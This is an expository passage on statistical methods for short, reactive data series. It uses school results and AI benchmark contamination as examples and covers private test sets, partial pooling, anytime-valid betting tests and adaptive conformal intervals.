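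Developers can wear out an AI test in the same way, so some newer tests keep questions private. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a released part, a private part for its leaderboard, and 672 reserve questions that will replace the private part if it leaks. A model that does much better on the released questions than on the private ones has probably trained on them. Among the first 13 models, the two scores differed by at most 0.16 points. In *GIM* (2026), another test, public and private scores for 47 model configurations had a correlation of 0.97.

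The public and private questions in a test may also differ in difficulty. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones. A new model that scores equally on both might therefore have gained almost four points from seeing the public questions. Comparing each model's gap with those of earlier models is safer than expecting a gap of zero.

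Rewriting old questions is a poor substitute for writing new ones. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of 100 arithmetic questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 points on rewritten versions the models had not seen. Comparing the two versions would therefore show only 6 points of the leak's effect. They estimate that this comparison hides about 76 per cent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 per cent.

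*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes to contamination, and even new private questions block only one of them. A model may still have read the documents on which a question is based, learned how an event turned out before being asked to predict it, or practised on thousands of similar questions, or it may find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Private questions also do not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

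Secrecy can also misdirect effort. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated AI companies competing for users and funding. In the simulation, hiding the test questions and how much each ability counted brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further away on a few. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown that real companies respond this way.

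### Many short series in one model

A researcher with six results from each of 50 schools can estimate all the schools' averages together with a hierarchical model. The model treats the averages as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates. Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies it to AI tests, describes it as a middle course between treating all units as identical and treating each separately.

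Suppose each school's results vary independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the schools' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points around 60. A six-year average then has a sampling variance of 9/6 = 1.5, while the variance between schools is 4. The best estimate gives a school's own average a weight of 4/(4 + 1.5) = 0.73 and the overall average the rest, so a school that averages 66 gets an estimate of 64.4. An analyst with only one series would have to choose a prior, but here the other schools provide it. The analyst still has to assume that the schools are similar enough for one school's results to help estimate another's average.

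Pooling reduces random error but not an error that all the series share. Averaging estimates of ρ from 50 independent schools, each with 20 results, reduces the random error from about 0.18 to 0.025, but if the true ρ is 0.6, the average is still 0.46. The resulting interval, 0.46 ± 0.05, is narrow but excludes the true value. The usual correction for this bias works much better once the random error is small.

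A reaction that all the schools share is harder to correct. Suppose league tables make every school's results rise steadily by 3 points over six years. This false trend of 0.60 points a year is smaller than the standard error for one school. Averaging over 50 schools reduces the standard error to 0.10 but leaves the false trend unchanged, so the trend is then six standard errors from zero.

Including schools without published tables would reveal the problem. If 25 of the 50 had none, their average trend would be zero, give or take 0.28 points a year, and the difference between the two groups would estimate the reaction at 0.60 ± 0.40. Like the Welsh study, this comparison assumes that the two groups' trends would otherwise be parallel. It also assumes that the reaction doesn't spread from one group to the other. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained small models on half of a set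 of 120 arithmetic questions, and the advantage seemed to spread to the other half, so the unused questions were not a clean comparison group.

A hierarchical model can also give an estimate where the data contain almost no evidence. Suppose one AI model has been tested only with one company's software for running agents, and a second AI model only with another company's software. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) warns that a prior can produce an estimate of the difference between the two AI models, but cannot replace testing them with the same software. An analyst should check which AI models share software and tasks before trusting the ranking.

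### Looking at the data repeatedly

People who follow a series usually check it whenever a new result arrives, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one look, planned in advance. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level after each of 20 results, and stops at the first significant test, will find an effect in about 25 per cent of series that have none. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

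Anytime-valid inference remains valid however many times researchers check the data. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts a school's pass rate each year and claims that the result is equally likely to be above or below her forecast. A sceptic thinks her forecasts are too low. He starts with £1 and each year bets half his money, at even odds, that the result will be above the forecast. His money grows by half when he is right and halves when he is wrong.

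If the forecaster's claim is true, the sceptic's expected wealth stays at £1 however long he plays. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that his chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. He can therefore check his wealth every year and reject her claim at the 5 per cent level if he has £20 or more. Eight results in a row above the forecast would give him £25.63, which is enough to reject it.

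This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. If 75 per cent of results really fall above the forecast, the sceptic has about a 53 per cent chance of reaching £20 within 20 years. A test planned for year 20, which rejects the claim if at least 15 results are above the forecast, has a 62 per cent chance of doing so. Both have about a 2 per cent risk of a false alarm over the 20 years. But the sceptic may reach £20 early, and if he has not reached it by year 20, he can carry on.

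The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have, say, a 95 per cent chance of all containing their true values. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use one to compare two forecasters' accuracy. Their method avoids two of the main difficulties with reflexive series, because it does not assume stationarity and works even if the outcomes react to the forecasts.

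It does so by estimating only the average difference in the forecasters' expected accuracy so far, given the forecasts they made and the events that followed. It does not show who will do better next year, or who would have done better if nobody had read the forecasts. The intervals are also wide at first. The simplest version, tuned for 20 rounds, would give an interval of about ±0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. In an example with 25,165 baseball games, it took about 10,000 games for the interval to show that betting odds were more accurate than forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

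Anytime-valid methods are more useful within a single AI test, which may have thousands of questions. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports that identifying the top three of 395 models on one large test took 6.2 per cent of the full evaluation, because the method could stop testing most models early. This saves a lot of computing but doesn't add data points to a trend across models.

### Intervals that adjust to past misses

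A forecaster can build an interval from her own past errors. If 90 per cent of them were smaller than 5 points, she can publish her next forecast with a margin of ± 5. Such a conformal interval has approximately the right coverage if past and future errors are exchangeable, which is doubtful when people adapt. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace this assumption with a rule that widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success:

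α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate the forecaster uses to set the interval in round t, and err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the interval adjusts. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. After T rounds, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

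(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ)

The table gives this limit for a starting value of 0.1.

| Rounds | Largest possible difference from the target | Possible share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 to 100% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0 to 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 8.1 to 11.9% |

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, so it would hold even if people read each interval and tried to make the result fall outside it. But over 20 rounds, it allows every interval to miss. The actual record could be much better than this worst case, but a forecaster could hardly check that from 20 rounds, because she would expect only two misses. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that when misses are rare, the real sample size is the number of misses.

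A larger step gives a tighter limit but a less useful interval. With γ = 0.5, the limit at 20 rounds is 0.14, but a miss in the first round would lower α(t) from 0.1 to −0.35. The method makes the interval infinitely wide whenever α(t) is below zero, so the next seven intervals would be infinitely wide and would all count as successes.

Even after 1,000 rounds, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so the misses could cluster in a crisis, when accurate intervals matter most. In tests on stock-market volatility, the method kept local coverage close to 90 per cent through the 2008 crisis while a fixed rule failed, but those tests used thousands of trading days. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives limits for shorter periods under further assumptions.

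### What a report should state

A report on a short series about subjects that react to being studied should state exactly what it estimates and for which period. If it estimates "the effect of tutoring on pupils who sat an earlier test, 2021 to 2024", its uncertainty interval covers only that effect, not "the effect of tutoring" in general. In an empirical example in *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, effects tended to vary more over time than would be expected from their reported statistical error.

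Readers also need to know who was aware of the measurement, when they found out and what they could gain from a good result. For an AI test, this includes whether developers had seen the questions and whether the model could search the web. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form on which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. In their audit of 41 documents, only 13 per cent reported how hard evaluators had tried to get the best performance from a model, and none addressed all five ways answers can reach the model. The people coding the documents often disagreed, so these figures are approximate, but the gaps in reporting are probably large.

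If nobody has measured the reaction to being studied, researchers can still report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Opoku and Banahene do this for leaked test questions, and the same arithmetic applies to a school policy. Suppose results rose by 8 points (6 to 10) in schools with a new scheme and by 2 points (1 to 3) in comparison schools. Staff in the scheme's schools knew researchers were interested in them, so their reaction might have differed from the comparison schools' by up to r points in either direction. The scheme's effect then lies between 6 − 3 − r and 10 − 1 + r.

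The interval runs from 3 to 9 points if r is zero, and from 0 to 12 if r is 3. The scheme therefore seems to work unless the reactions differed by more than 3 points. If both original intervals have 95 per cent coverage and the assumed limit on r is right, the combined interval has at least 90 per cent coverage. Readers can compare that limit with measured reactions, which range from almost nothing in many trials to about 9 points in the Kenyan study.

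Researchers should also report rival models that fit the data about equally well, and make a dated forecast that could count against one of them. The plan for *AusClinBench*, written on 10 July 2026 before anyone had run a model, set a threshold of 90 per cent accuracy for the leading model. The model would pass if its whole confidence interval lay above the threshold and fail if the whole interval lay below it. If the interval crossed the threshold, the plan required more questions instead of a verdict.

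If publishing a forecast could change the outcome, researchers can leave a sealed, dated copy with someone else, or make the forecast conditional on how people respond, as Boeken and colleagues propose. Suppose a school's pass rate has risen from 50 to 60 per cent over 20 years, and researchers forecast the rate five years from now. If the rate varies by 3 points around a line that rises half a point a year, it should be between about 57 and 68 per cent. If it follows a random walk with yearly steps of 2 points and no drift, the range is about 51 to 69. A result of 54 would count against the rising line but not the random walk, while a result of 62 would be consistent with both.
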